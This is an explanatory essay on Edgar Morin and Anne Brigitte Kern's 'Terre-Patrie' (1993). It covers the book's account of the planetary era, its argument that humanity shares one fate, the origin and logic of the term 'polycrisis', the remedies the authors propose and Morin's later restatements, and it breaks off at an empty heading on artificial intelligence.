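# Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern's "Terre-Patrie" (1993) and the origin of the word "polycrisis"

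## What is "Terre-Patrie", and why does it say that humanity shares one fate?

*Terre-Patrie* (Éditions du Seuil, 1993) is a book of history, philosophy and politics that the French sociologist Edgar Morin wrote with Anne Brigitte Kern. The title joins the French words for "Earth" and "homeland", and the 1999 English translation is titled *Homeland Earth*. *Terre-Patrie* argues that five centuries of conquest, trade, war and technology have tied all human beings to one fate, and that they now need to recognise the planet as their common home. It also uses the word *polycrise*, or polycrisis, for a set of crises so entangled that nobody can rank one first or solve one without the others.

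### The authors and their moment

Morin was born Edgar Nahoum on 8 July 1921 and died on 29 May 2026, according to *Hommage à Edgar Morin* (2026), a tribute in the Luxembourg newspaper Tageblatt. He took the name Morin in the French Resistance. According to Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales's *Biography Edgar Morin*, he joined the Communist Party during the war and drew away from it as it followed Stalin, and the party expelled him in 1951 over an article in *France Observateur*. That year he joined the CNRS, France's national research centre. He became interested in cybernetics and systems theory during a stay at the Salk Institute in California in 1969, and drew on both for the theory of complexity he set out in the six volumes of *La Méthode* (1977–2004). The theory's basic idea is the recursive loop, in which effects act back on their own causes. Much of *Terre-Patrie* applies that idea to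 world history.

Kern's share in the book is harder to determine. The English edition is credited as "by Edgar Morin with Anne Brigitte Kern". In the introduction to the Brazilian translation, *Terra-Pátria* (1995), Juremir Machado da Silva writes only that she collaborated. Neither wording shows how the two divided the work. In at least one place the text switches to the first person singular to refer to an earlier book by Morin, which suggests that the voice is mainly his.

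Morin and Kern wrote *Terre-Patrie* at a moment of disappointment. The Soviet bloc had collapsed between 1987 and 1991, but the Gulf War, the break-up of Yugoslavia and fighting between Armenians and Azeris had undermined hopes of a peaceful order. In June 1992, 175 states had met at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro to discuss the environment. The book mentions Bill Clinton's inauguration, so they were still writing in early 1993. In *From Homeland Earth; A New Manifesto For The New Millennium*, the English version of the book's conclusion, Morin (2005) writes that what seemed to be a sunrise in 1989–1990 was really "the dazzling sight of an exploding supernova".

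"Terre-Patrie" has eight chapters between a prologue and a conclusion. Chapter 1 covers the history of the world since 1492, chapter 2 describes where human beings come from, and chapter 3 diagnoses the planet's crises. The remaining five cover goals, what is realistic, politics, a reform of thinking, and an ethic for people who no longer expect salvation.

### How the planet became one

At the end of the fifteenth century, Europe's western edge did not stand out. Ming China was one of the world's leading civilisations, the Ottoman empire was the greatest power in Europe, and Tenochtitlan and Cuzco surpassed Madrid, Paris and London in population and monuments. The tools of European expansion, such as the compass, gunpowder and paper, had come from China. Then, from 1492, a few small nations set out to conquer the globe. Morin and Kern call what followed the planetary era, the period in which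 all parts of the Earth came into contact, and they want this name to replace "modern times". Copernicus is also part of the era's beginning, because in those decades people learned that the Earth is only one planet among others. Europe could have learned modesty from this, but they write that it forgot its own provinciality by installing its rule over everyone else.

Microbes were the first to cross between Europe and the Americas. Influenza and tuberculosis struck the peoples of the Americas, while syphilis spread the other way and reached Shanghai. Plants and animals followed. Potatoes ended the chronic food shortages of central and northern Europe, cassava became the main food of Africa, and the Americas received horses, cattle, sugar cane and coffee. Europeans also shipped captured Africans across the Atlantic, at first to replace the Indians killed by disease and exploitation, and later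 to work on the great plantations. The contact that connected the world was therefore violent from the start. Morin and Kern call the planetary era so far, in which the world is connected but ruled by violence and domination, the "planetary iron age", and they do not think it has ended.

In the nineteenth century European empires carried the process further. According to "Terre-Patrie", Britain alone held a fifth of the Earth's surface at the start of the twentieth century, with 428 million subjects, a quarter of humanity. Canals at Suez and Panama joined the oceans, tens of millions of people emigrated, and between 1863 and 1873 the main European states adopted the gold standard, which made the trade centred on London a single system. Resistance to Europe also spread European methods and institutions. Japan beat Russia at Port Arthur in 1905 with Western techniques and weapons, and colonised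 peoples adopted the European model of the nation-state to free themselves from European rule. Ideas of a single humanity spread too, from the rights of man to Darwin's common descent, as did theories of superior and inferior races.

Morin and Kern describe the First World War as the first great common denominator of humanity, uniting people through death. A shot in Sarajevo led to an Austrian ultimatum to Serbia, then to mobilisation in Russia, Germany and France, and colonial ties brought Senegalese and Algerian soldiers to the European front. The Wall Street crash of 1929 had a similar reach. Two years later a quarter of the workforce in the industrial countries was unemployed, and the misery in Germany helped bring Hitler to power. Morin and Kern put the death toll of the Second World War at 50 million. In all these cases people depended on one another long before they felt any solidarity,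 which later poses a problem for the argument.

"Terre-Patrie" describes the iron age as entering a Damoclean phase with the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. The name comes from the ancient story of Damocles, who sits at a banquet under a sword that hangs by a hair. A Damoclean threat is a lasting danger that humanity will destroy itself. Nuclear weapons were the first. The second was ecological. It came into view with the alarm of 1970–1972, the time of the Meadows report to the Club of Rome, and grew in the 1980s with the Chernobyl disaster and warnings about the greenhouse effect. The claim that humanity shares one fate rests mostly on these two dangers. The Aztec empire could perish while Spain prospered, but after 1945 a war between great powers could kill everyone.

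### A wage claim in Germany and the price of cocoa

Ordinary economic life ties people together too. The world economy, as Morin and Kern see it, has become a whole in which every part depends on the rest and the whole suffers from trouble in any part. When the price of coffee falls, farmers in Colombia turn to coca, the coca supplies drug networks around the world, and the profits end up in banks in countries such as Switzerland. The authors' second example runs the other way, from a rich country to a poor one. German workers ask for 5% more pay, and cocoa from Ivory Coast loses value:

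1. The German central bank fears inflation, so it restricts the supply of money and raises interest rates.
2. The Bank of France does the same, to keep capital from leaving for Germany.
3. Japanese money also moves to Germany.
4. The United States, now short of money, raises its own rates.
5. Consumption falls across the world, and economic activity falls with it.
6. Third World countries, whose interest rates follow the world's, have to pay more on what they owe.
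7. Demand for their exports drops and raw materials get cheaper, cocoa among them.

Each link is ordinary economics, and Morin and Kern claim only that a wage demand *can* have this effect. They give no figures for how much of the shock reaches Ivory Coast, and any link might fail. The German bank, for example, could decide that the claim is harmless and leave its rates alone. The sixth link does not really cause the seventh, but it explains why the fall hurts so much, since Ivory Coast earns less from cocoa just when its debts cost more. The example is good evidence of interdependence, but it also shows that farmers can be hurt by wage bargaining in which they had no say, and that the bargainers will never notice. Morin and Kern recognise this when they write that economic globalisation both unites and divides, and they estimate that the richest 20% of people consume 80% of the world's products.

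Their image of the hologram shows the same unevenness. Every point of a hologram contains information about the whole picture, and they suggest that the whole world is now present in each person's day. A European wakes to a Japanese radio, drinks tea from Ceylon, wears Egyptian cotton and Australian wool, and in the evening listens to a German symphony under a Korean conductor. An African in a shanty town doesn't share these comforts but is still part of the planetary circuit. Industrial single-crop farming has driven him from the village where he fed himself, and he now needs a wage. World prices for cocoa and sugar affect his daily life. He wears T-shirts with American slogans and dances to music with African rhythms that slaves took to the Americas and that have since come back. Rich or poor, each person carries the planet within them without knowing it. The image illustrates dependence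 better than equality, because the European receives goods from around the world while the African is mostly affected by changes in their prices.

Some people had begun to notice. For the second half of the twentieth century Morin and Kern list eight signs of a planetary awareness:

- the persistent nuclear threat;
- the ecological awareness that found expression at Rio;
- the entry of the decolonised countries, with some 1.5 billion people, onto the world stage;
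- habits and ways of life that cross borders;
- a world culture of translated novels and ideas;
- a planetary folklore of cinema, jazz, tango and rock;
- television, which brings distant wars and famines to the dinner table;
- the sight of the Earth from the Moon in 1969.

They are cautious about how much these signs show. Shared habits also make local ones less distinct. Television moves viewers to send clothes and money, but only for the suffering a camera happens to show. The feeling passes quickly, so people feel planetary only in flashes, as Morin and Kern put it.

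### From a common origin to a homeland

To call the Earth a homeland, Morin and Kern need to show that humans share ancestry and attachment as well as dangers. Chapter 2, whose title compares human origins to an identity card, covers the ancestry. The carbon in human bodies formed in stars older than the Sun, and all living things probably descend from a single ancestor. Every human population belongs to one species and can have children with any other. Humans also have feelings in common. Children born deaf and blind smile, cry and laugh although they can't have copied anyone, an observation that Morin and Kern take from the ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt. Humans had therefore long been one biological species, and in Morin and Kern's account the planetary era adds the web of communication, trade and culture that can turn the species into a humanity.

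The attachment comes from the idea of *patrie*, a feminine French noun that contains the Latin word for father. Morin and Kern say that people love their nation as a mother and obey its state as a father. Above all, the nation makes brothers of millions of unrelated people. They reason that if it could do this for Bretons and Provençals, the Earth might do it for everyone. The book's conclusion adds a practical argument that although people may one day travel to other worlds, those worlds are burning or frozen, and lifeless. "We must preserve, we must save our Homeland," writes Morin. The comparison with the nation is weak in one respect, because nations have had armies, schools and very often an enemy to help unite their people, and a planetary homeland has no foreigners to define itself against. Morin and Kern regard the habit of having enemies as part of the barbarism they want to leave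 behind, and they admit how hard people find it to live without a scapegoat.

Morin and Kern see diversity as part of human unity, an idea they express with the Latin phrase *unitas multiplex*, a unity that is multiple. One kind of brain produces thousands of languages, myths and characters. Making cultures uniform would therefore destroy part of what unites humanity. It would also destroy knowledge, since traditional societies hold skills and wisdom that industrial ones have neglected. But Morin and Kern do not want cultures kept isolated and unchanged, because each has its blind spots and each grew out of mixture. Flamenco, often regarded as the purest of traditions, combines Arab, Jewish and Spanish elements that the Gitanos of Andalusia made into something of their own. Morin and Kern therefore want to protect cultures and also open them to outside influence. They concede that these aims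 conflict, because the mixed, cosmopolitan culture they hope for tends to dissolve the identities they want to save. They offer no rule for deciding which aim should give way in a particular case.

### Does interdependence make a community?

In the book, a community of fate is a group of people bound together because they all face the same dangers and outcomes. The history in chapter 1 shows that people on different continents affect one another and that some dangers could reach everyone, but these facts alone don't establish fellowship. Passengers on a sinking ship share a fate, yet they may fight over the lifeboats, and those with cabins on the upper deck have a better chance of surviving.

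People share some of these dangers more equally than others. A full nuclear war would leave few people anywhere with much to hope for, so "one fate" is close to literal in that case. The phrase fits the ecological threat less well, because drought, floods and exhausted soils affect some countries more than others, and the rich can pay to escape many of them for a time. It hardly fits the world economy at all, as the example of the cocoa farmer shows.

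The other difficulty is deeper, and much of the evidence for it comes from Morin and Kern themselves. On their account, the planetary era itself helps to divide the planet. In the first half of the twentieth century, interdependence took the form of two world wars. They observe that peoples who had once ignored each other became hostile precisely because they came into communication. In chapter 3 they add that a uniform world civilisation and a loss of faith in the future push people back towards ethnic and religious roots, and that the nation-state offers them shelter there.

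At the end of chapter 1, Morin and Kern hold that the community of fate already exists, as a fact about causes and dangers, but that a common awareness of it has yet to be created. In the English conclusion, they write that the realisation of "our common earthly fate" *ought* to be the key to the turn of the millennium, not that it will be. The objection that danger does not breed solidarity by itself therefore does not contradict Morin.

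Danger itself might help close the gap once people see it, and Morin quotes the poet Hölderlin, for whom that which saves also grows where danger threatens. But the larger part of his answer is an ethic. Morin argues that human fellowship should rest "on the realization that we are lost, not on the illusion of salvation". Being lost means living on a small planet that will one day die with its sun, with no god or law of history to guarantee a rescue. People should be brothers because they are all in this position, whatever they own and wherever they live. Morin, a former communist, is rejecting Marxism as well, since the book treats it as a religion of salvation on Earth.

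This answers the complaint about unequal exposure better than the talk of threats does, because everyone dies. But people were just as mortal before 1492, and that did not make them brothers. Morin himself writes that "always and everywhere, hatred and contempt have prevailed over friendship and understanding." If mortality has not united people so far, any new pressure to unite has to come from what is specific to the planetary era, such as its weapons, its markets and its damaged biosphere. Apart from all-out nuclear war, these do not affect everyone equally. The step from interdependence to community therefore remains a well-reasoned appeal that people are free to refuse. Morin acknowledges that "rescue may be unequal to the peril."

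## What does the book mean by "polycrisis", and does its argument hold?

In chapter 3 of *Terre-Patrie*, Morin and Kern list nine planetary problems, argue that these make one another worse, and conclude that this interaction is the main problem. They call it a polycrisis. Governments usually treat weapons, markets and the damaged biosphere as separate matters, each with its own ministry and experts, which Morin and Kern think is a mistake. Their argument rests on a theory of crisis that Morin worked out in 1976.

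### What makes something a crisis

Morin published that theory as "Pour une crisologie" (roughly "towards a science of crisis") in a special issue of the journal *Communications*. He complained that the word "crisis" had become nearly useless. People spoke of a crisis of capitalism, of the couple, of youth and of law, and conveyed only that something was going wrong. In a line quoted in *Gouverner les crises* (2025), Morin notes that the Greek *krisis* meant a decision. Le Moigne, in *Si le concept de crise est concevable, alors…*, quotes Morin as saying that today crisis means indecision ("Aujourd'hui crise signifie indécision").

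To make the word meaningful again, Morin asked what a society must be like to have crises at all. Milani (2010) sets out his answer in *La sociologie face à la crise. Una rilettura di Edgar Morin*. The members of a society compete and quarrel as well as cooperate, so it could always break up. Regulation limits the quarrels, and society also has to keep rebuilding itself from its rules, norms and know-how. Much of the regulation works by negative feedback, which counteracts a change and keeps a system stable, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. Positive feedback amplifies a change. In a bank run, for example, each withdrawal frightens other depositors into withdrawing too.

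A crisis begins when regulation fails. An outside shock can cause the failure, but Morin was more interested in failures that grow out of processes nobody had thought disruptive. Uncertainty rises and institutions seize up. Deviations that regulation would once have damped now reinforce themselves, and partners become rivals. Rulers face a double bind because they can neither tolerate the disorder nor suppress it. Some people look for new solutions while others look for someone to blame, often a minority. Milani explains that the outcome may be progress or regression, and is often both, as when an economy advances while political life decays. Bachta (2021), in *Coronavirus, crise, métamorphose et pensée complexe chez Morin*, likewise stresses that for Morin a crisis can move a society forward but will not necessarily do so.

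Morin and Kern reduce all this to four signs: growing uncertainty, failing negative feedback, growing positive feedback, and a simultaneous increase in dangers and opportunities. They find all four in the world of 1993. Nobody can forecast the future reliably any more. The nuclear balance of terror has broken down, while population, industry and technology grow without control. The dangers are deadly, but awareness of them might save humanity. Morin and Kern consider the view that turbulence is the planet's normal condition, but they answer it only by showing that the signs fit. This answer is weak because the signs have no thresholds. Without some measure of how much uncertainty is too much, most decades of the twentieth century would qualify.

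### Where the word comes from

The theory is therefore seventeen years older than the word. Patel, in *Polycrisis*, traces "la polycrise" to a subheading in the 1993 book, and Mesnil-Duprat (2026), in *From Crisology to Polycrisis*, agrees on the date. None of the early uses that Mesnil-Duprat found in other languages predates the book. One is in its Argentine translation, also from 1993, another is in a Colombian economics journal from 1995, and two Chinese versions date from 1997. But the survey of languages begins in 1990, so it can't rule out that someone used the word before then.

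The historian Gary Gerstle reads the word "polycrisis" as a reaction to the uncertainty that followed the Soviet collapse. Patel disagrees, pointing to Morin's involvement with the student protests of 1968 and, soon after, the environmental movement. The dates support Patel on the origin of the theory, since Morin was already arguing in a 1968 essay that a crisis exposes what ordinary times conceal. But Gerstle is partly right about what prompted the word, because the Soviet collapse gave the 1993 book one of its main examples.

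### Nine problems

Morin and Kern divide the problems into those everyone can see and those people notice less clearly. The first obvious problem is the world economy. Markets partly regulate themselves, but they rely on a coherent set of institutions, which the planet as a whole lacks. International competition drives firms into a cycle of raising productivity to cut costs and cutting costs to raise productivity. New technology destroys jobs in the process. Morin and Kern note in a footnote that the car industry also created work for mechanics and dealers, whereas computing did not.

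The second evident problem is population, which had grown from one billion in 1800 to about six billion by the book's count, with ten billion forecast for 2050. The third is ecological damage, which ranges from local disasters with distant effects, such as the chemical leak at Bhopal, to changes in the whole atmosphere. The fourth is the crisis of development. Western and Soviet leaders had each offered poor countries a model to copy, and by 1993 both models had failed in many of those countries.

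The first of the less evident problems is the splitting of the world into nation-states. Old states such as France had centuries to absorb their various peoples, but states formed from broken empires in the twentieth century did not, and many of them expel or persecute minorities that the empires had tolerated. Having about two hundred sovereign states also makes it harder to form the larger federations that the world's common problems require. The second problem is the loss of faith in the future. Until the 1970s, liberals and communists alike expected progress, even after two world wars. Revelations about the socialist countries, the Western slump after 1973, and famine and civil war in parts of the Third World then undermined that belief. Morin and Kern see the resulting turn to the past in the religious and national revivals of the late 1970s, including Khomeini's rise in Iran.

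Morin and Kern then return to development, arguing that it does harm even where it succeeds. Planners who equate it with economic growth overlook identity, community and culture, and destroy skills that took millennia to build up. The fourth of the less evident problems is distress in the rich societies that serve as the model. Their members have gained comfort and freedom but lost older ties. Because the resulting distress shows up as insomnia or ulcers, people take it to a doctor individually, and nobody recognises it as a social problem. Morin and Kern rely on observations here and give no figures on how common such distress is or whether it has increased.

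### Technoscience and the artificial machine

The last problem on the list is uncontrolled technoscience, a single process in which science and technology drive each other. Morin and Kern object less to machines than to the habit of organising people as if they were machine parts. They call this the logic of the artificial machine and explain it by comparison with living things.

An artificial machine is made of very reliable parts but is less reliable than any of them, because one local fault can stop the whole machine until someone repairs it from outside. A living body outlasts its parts because it repairs itself, replacing proteins that decay quickly and cells that die. A machine follows a program, while a living being can also follow a strategy, inventing its behaviour as circumstances change.

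When managers apply the logic of machines to people, they prefer programs to initiative, narrow specialists to general competence, and the clock to natural rhythms. This began in factories and spread to offices, farms, travel and leisure. The book cites the sociologist George Ritzer's term for this trend, the "McDonaldisation" of society. Specialists who each see one part of a problem then design projects that leave out an essential dimension. Examples include the Aswan dam and the Soviet plan to divert Siberian rivers. Citizens lose their say because every question now seems technical.

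Computers complicate the contrast, as Morin and Kern partly admit. They say that computers have only very recently given artificial machines a general intelligence that can be applied to various problems. They also hope that people will gradually build a more complex logic into computers, and that robots and computerised control will take over the most narrowly specialised work. On this view, the machine's logic belongs to particular machines and the institutions modelled on them, and people could change both. Technology could therefore help to undo what it has done, so the book is less hostile to technology than the phrase "uncontrolled technoscience" suggests.

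### The James Bay dams and the former Soviet bloc

The book's fullest example of harmful development comes from northern Quebec. The utility Hydro-Québec built large dams around James Bay to supply cheap electricity and attract aluminium plants. It bought part of the land from the Cree, who used the money to settle in houses with modern appliances. But the new reservoirs cut caribou migration routes, and the fish became inedible. Hunters and fishermen went to work on the dams and lost those jobs when construction ended. According to Morin and Kern, the old then sat idle, many of the young drank, and women who had eaten fish and meat grew obese on starch and sweets. The community dissolved, and no new one replaced it.

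The case clearly illustrates how a project that makes sense as electricity supply can do ecological, economic, medical and cultural damage at once, but it is thin evidence. Morin and Kern cite no source, quote no Cree, and declare a whole people unhappy and on the way to disappearing. A polycrisis also needs effects that feed back into their causes, and here the harm runs mostly in one direction, from the dams to the Cree. Nothing in the account shows the Cree's distress making Hydro-Québec's situation worse, so the case is a cascade rather than a polycrisis.

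The former Soviet bloc fits the concept better. Between Gdansk and Vladivostok, the authors see three crises at work:

- In politics, totalitarian rule had collapsed and left only fragile beginnings of democracy.
- In the economy, people had lost the modest security of the old system before they gained any benefits from the new one.
- In national life, peoples who had just won sovereignty faced minorities who demanded the same right, and quarrelled with the nations from which those minorities came.

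Morin and Kern argue that economic misery encourages nationalism, and that the two together make new dictatorships more likely. They say the three crises sustain one another, but the links they describe here all run one way. Later in the chapter they add a link in the other direction, with nationalism disrupting the economy. Authoritarian rule has since returned in Russia and Belarus, but Poland, where Gdansk lies, joined the European Union in 2004. Morin and Kern had left the outcome open, writing that nobody knew what would come of the meeting between integration from the West and disintegration from the East.

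### The argument for a polycrisis

Once the inventory is complete, the authors ask which problem is the most important. Their reasoning takes less than a page, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. It would help to rank the crises, because people could then concentrate on the main one.
2. Technoscience is the best candidate. It drives development and shapes modern civilisation, and it brought about both the population explosion and the ecological threat.
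3. Yet controlling technoscience today would not by itself put development right, cure the malaise of rich societies, end fragmented thinking, or remove the demographic and ecological problems.
4. Technoscience also depends on the civilisation that depends on it, so nobody can deal with it in isolation.
5. The other crises act on one another too. Loss of faith in the future feeds nationalism, nationalism feeds economic disorder, and economic disorder feeds the splitting of the world into hostile states.
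6. So no single problem governs the rest.

"Terre-Patrie" argues, in the English translation that Patel quotes, that there is "no single vital problem, but many vital problems", and that their "complex intersolidarity" is what "constitutes the number one vital problem". "Intersolidarity" here means interdependence rather than fellow feeling, so a change in one problem affects the others.

Morin and Kern then judge how serious the crisis is by the strength of the positive feedback and the size of the dangers. They see the whole economic and technical history of the West since the late eighteenth century as one enormous positive feedback, which destroyed traditional societies but also produced a new civilisation with its own literature and music. They fear that this process has passed a critical point and will now run out of control, with nuclear and ecological catastrophe among the possible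 results. It might also produce something new and better, but only if people first regain control by slowing it down.

Morin and Kern call the resulting condition "agony". In ordinary French, *agonie* means the last struggle before death, but they widen it to a struggle in which the signs of death and of birth are hard to tell apart. According to Mesnil-Duprat, the English edition translates the heading as "A Life-and-Death Struggle?". Morin and Kern associate death with an alliance of two barbarisms, an old one of hatred and fanaticism and a new one of cold, anonymous administration, which combined at Auschwitz, in the Soviet camps of Kolyma and at Hiroshima. They associate birth with a worldwide demand for peace, democracy and tolerance. The struggle could end in general catastrophe, drag on as a kind of planetary Middle Ages, or lead to metamorphosis, a deep change in which humanity would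 become something new and keep part of what it was.

### Does it follow that no problem comes first?

The argument's weak step is from the third premise to the conclusion. Controlling technoscience would not solve everything, but it could still deserve priority. Similarly, when a patient's diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease aggravate one another, a doctor may have good reason to start by controlling the blood sugar, even though that won't repair the kidneys. To show that no problem has priority, Morin and Kern would have to compare how much progress on each would help with the others. They try this only with technoscience, and never ask how much would improve if, say, nationalism subsided.

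Mutual dependence does not settle the matter either, because technoscience and civilisation may depend on each other while one has far more influence. Morin and Kern themselves give technoscience a special place. A few pages before the polycrisis passage, they describe it as the core and motor of the planetary agony, and add that every threat to humanity as a whole has at least one cause in science and technology. Just after the passage, they first ask for a brake on technical advance. Morin seems to have kept leaning this way. In Bachta's reading, the 2010 article "Éloge de la métamorphose" treats the surge of technology, science and the economy as the central problem, responsible for all of humanity's present troubles.

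One can reconcile these statements by separating explanation from treatment. Technoscience may explain more of the trouble than anything else does, yet nobody can fix it in isolation, because the firms, armies and states that drive it would remain. This is probably what Morin and Kern mean, and it is sensible, but more modest than their conclusion. It is a reason to distrust single remedies of the kind Hydro-Québec's engineers might have offered, but governments could still decide that some problems deserve most of their effort.

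*Terre-Patrie* also asserts its causal chains without measuring any of them, though their effect depends on how strong the links are. If each unit of economic trouble adds *a* units of nationalism, and each unit of nationalism adds *b* units of economic trouble, then one initial unit of economic trouble grows to 1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − *ab*) as long as *ab* is less than 1. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the trouble grows by a third and then levels off. If both are 0.9, it levels off at more than five times its initial size. It grows without limit only if *ab* is at least 1. The two crises feed each other in all three cases, but only the last is a runaway, and the others could call for ordinary policies. The 1976 theory is right to ask whether regulation still holds, but the 1993 book does not investigate this.

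Some links between the planet's problems are negative feedbacks, which the polycrisis passage leaves out. Morin and Kern list population growth among the positive feedbacks, but they also note that families have fewer children as they become better off, that births in Europe fell sharply and unexpectedly after the 1950s, and that growth therefore need not continue exponentially. Rising prosperity, which does much harm elsewhere in the chapter, slows population growth. The forecast of ten billion people in 2050 has held up fairly well, since the United Nations' 2024 projections put the figure at about 9.7 billion, but those projections also show growth slowing, with a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

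## What did the book propose, and how did Morin later restate it?

In the last five chapters of *Terre-Patrie*, Morin and Kern set out goals, a way to act when nobody can foresee the results, and a change in how people think. They propose few ordinary policies, because separate remedies will not help much if nobody can solve one crisis in isolation. They expect the work to take several centuries.

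### Conserve, resist and transform

Morin and Kern want humanity to survive and to continue what they call hominisation, the process by which an animal species became human and which they regard as unfinished. Survival is a conservative aim, because people have to protect cultures, species, political freedoms and human life. Continuing hominisation requires changing nearly every relationship, including those between individuals, between nations, and between people and technology or nature. Although one aim calls for conservation and the other for change, each depends on the other. Humanity may not survive if it goes on as it is, and a transformation that wiped out existing cultures would destroy what it had to build with.

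Morin and Kern avoid the adjective "revolutionary" because they think it has become reactionary. Morin had long held this view. In a 1971 television interview quoted in Bellusci's *Edgar Morin* (2022), he said that a revolution that simplifies reality, the enemy and the struggle is a form of reaction.

Resistance is the third task. Morin had resisted Nazism and then Stalinism, and he thinks the duty to resist both hatred and anonymous administration continues in peacetime. The book's example of anonymous administration is the contaminated-blood affair, in which French haemophiliacs received blood products carrying HIV in the 1980s. Specialists and committees each dealt with their own part of the problem, and warnings went unheeded until the disaster had happened.

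### Development without the primacy of growth

For Morin and Kern, development should mean that people live with understanding, solidarity and compassion, and that nobody exploits or despises them. They would keep the market's capacity to regulate itself and capitalism's inventiveness, but make both serve these ends. By this standard, rich countries are underdeveloped too, morally and mentally.

Poor countries have knowledge that planners mistake for superstition. Anthropologists long attributed the Mexican way of preparing maize to magical beliefs, until researchers found that it lets the body absorb a nutrient that people living mainly on maize would otherwise lack. Morin and Kern still approve of wells, new energy sources and campaigns against disease, but they object when such help also destroys subsistence farming or brings money into places where neighbours used to help each other without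 payment.

The proposal is hard to turn into policy because it includes no way to measure progress. A government can see whether its score rises on the United Nations' Human Development Index, published since 1990, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, but there is no such score for compassion. Morin and Kern also want development to lead to things that do not themselves develop, such as the love of music, since Beethoven is not an improvement on Bach.

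### Slowing down

Morin and Kern want to slow technical and economic competition so that institutions can catch up. No country could do this alone without cutting itself off from the world economy, so they call for international regulation of growth and competition. As a precedent they cite supersonic passenger aircraft. The United States declined to adopt them, partly under pressure from environmentalists, and their use did not spread. Morin and Kern also suggest paying people by the task instead of by the hour, and extending the sabbatical year to every profession. Their eventual aim is a "meta-technical" era in which technology serves human purposes, with help from computers whose networks resemble the brain's.

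The aircraft precedent is encouraging, but it was an easy case. Supersonic airliners were noisy and expensive to run, and a single country could close much of their market. When a technology promises large profits or military advantage, each state has a reason to abandon an agreement to restrict it, and Morin and Kern do not explain what would hold the other states to it.

### A federated planet

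Morin and Kern write that nation-states have become too small for planetary problems and too large for local ones, but they do not want to abolish them. States would keep every matter they can handle at their own level but lose their absolute power over the peoples and individuals inside them. They would also join wider associations in Europe, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere. For example, Morin and Kern hoped that the Baltic countries, newly independent in 1991, would join a regional group with the Nordic countries and Russia, keep special ties with Russia, and protect their Russian minorities.

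A stronger United Nations would stand above these associations, with the power to police the world when a state attacked another state, a people or an ethnic group. Everyone would also hold planetary citizenship. Morin and Kern admit that this sounds utopian, but point out that in 212 the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship across an empire that Romans regarded as the whole world. The main difficulty, which the comparison leaves out, is that planetary citizenship needs the consent of the states whose power it would limit. Caracalla already ruled the empire and could issue an edict. Morin and Kern also say that the planetary public opinion such a politics requires has not even begun to form.

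### A reform of thinking and a gospel without salvation

Morin and Kern believe people will not build such institutions while they think about each subject in isolation. They call for a reform of thinking that would teach people to place each fact in its context and trace effects back to their causes. They give the green revolution as an example. Agronomists raised harvests and prevented famines by planting the single most productive variety of a crop over huge areas. But one disease to which that variety had no resistance could then destroy a whole season's crop, and growers had to bring back some genetic diversity. Morin and Kern compare ordinary politics to a pesticide, which kills the pest along with the species that kept it in check. A better policy, in their view, would resemble releasing a natural enemy of the pest and then carefully watching the consequences.

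The crop example partly supports the specialists, since experts also found the weakness and bred variety back in. Morin and Kern think citizens need enough general knowledge to judge what experts propose, which they call cognitive democracy. They recognise that the problem is circular, because schools cannot teach the new way of thinking until teachers have learned it, and teachers are themselves educated in schools.

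Morin and Kern's last remedy is the "gospel of perdition", an ethic of brotherhood among people who know they are lost. In chapter 8 they suggest that this ethic might even become a third kind of religion. Religions of the first kind have gods. Those of the second kind, such as communism and the cult of the nation, demand faith but deny being religions. The third kind would have no god, revelation or promised future, but would have room for doubt and perhaps for ritual. Morin and Kern turn to religion because they think reasons alone will not bind strangers together. But the religions they admire, Buddhism and Christianity, offered liberation or eternal life as well as compassion, and it is unclear how many people would join a religion without either promise.

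### "Impossible", and the answer from 1940

Morin and Kern raise an objection to their own proposal. Humanity already has the technical means to feed the hungry, reduce inequality and limit ecological damage, but doing so would take so many reforms at once, against such strong opposition, that it seems impossible. They call the situation logically desperate because the more radical the necessary change becomes, the more firmly existing habits and institutions block it.

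Their reply begins with the summer of 1940, when Germany dominated Europe and submitting seemed realistic. Charles de Gaulle judged that the Soviet Union and the United States would have to enter the war and that their greater strength would defeat Hitler. He was right, but Morin and Kern stress that he might not have been. As they tell it, a coup in Belgrade delayed Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union by several weeks, the Russian winter came early, and Japan drew the Americans in by attacking Pearl Harbor. Their second example of a surprise is Mikhail Gorbachev's appointment in 1985, which looked like a minor event, yet six years later the Soviet Union no longer existed.

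The reply then argues that any act soon escapes the intentions behind it, a principle Morin calls the ecology of action. French nobles hoped to recover old privileges when they pressed for the Estates General of 1789, but they ended up losing all of them. Inaction is a gamble too, because decay continues when nobody acts. Morin and Kern recommend making a wager, which means choosing a desirable future, admitting the risk, and keeping a strategy that can change or cancel the action if it goes wrong.

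This shows that the present balance of forces does not rule out change, but it does little to show that change is likely. People remember de Gaulle because he won, and a fair test would also count the exiles whose causes failed. The industrial strength of two countries still outside the war also gave him a specific reason for confidence. Morin and Kern can point to the growth of communications and trade, but they concede that other forces are pulling the world apart. Their plan also depends on many successes, while his depended on one. If it required ten reforms, each with an independent even chance of success, all ten would succeed about once in a thousand tries. The odds would be better if each reform made the next one easier, but the book does not show that this would happen.

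Chapter 5 also argues that new systems appear precisely when a situation has become logically impossible, as life did when chemical organisation could grow no more complex. Even if every great innovation came out of an impasse, many impasses might still end in collapse. The wager does not resolve this problem, because whether a bet is wise depends on the odds and the stake as well as the prize. The book's conclusion lists six principles of hope, among them that all good things in history were improbable beforehand, but Morin and Kern themselves warn that the same principles could work for the worst. They write that a better future is possible, but neither certain nor even probable.

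### Civilisation and education, 1997–1999

Morin's first major restatement, *Une politique de civilisation* (1997), written with the political scientist Sami Naïr, focuses more narrowly on the distress of rich societies. Its title is a phrase from *Terre-Patrie*. It proposes that politics should restore solidarity among isolated individuals, roots where life has become anonymous, conviviality where the quality of life has declined, and a sense of moral responsibility. The book keeps the idea of human development but brings it closer to what a national government or a town could attempt, and it gives less attention to a federated planet.

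Two years later Morin wrote *Les sept savoirs nécessaires à l'éducation du futur* for UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, turning the reform of thinking into a programme for teaching. Pupils would learn how knowledge goes wrong, how to see facts in context, what human beings are, and that they share the Earth and its dangers. They would also learn to face uncertainty, to understand one another, and to act as citizens of the planet. Morin keeps the idea of a community of fate and gives much more space to error and misunderstanding, but says little about slowing technical change or limiting state sovereignty. He also gives a definite starting point in the circle of schools and thinking, though he still relies on teachers who are willing to begin.

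### Artificial intelligence

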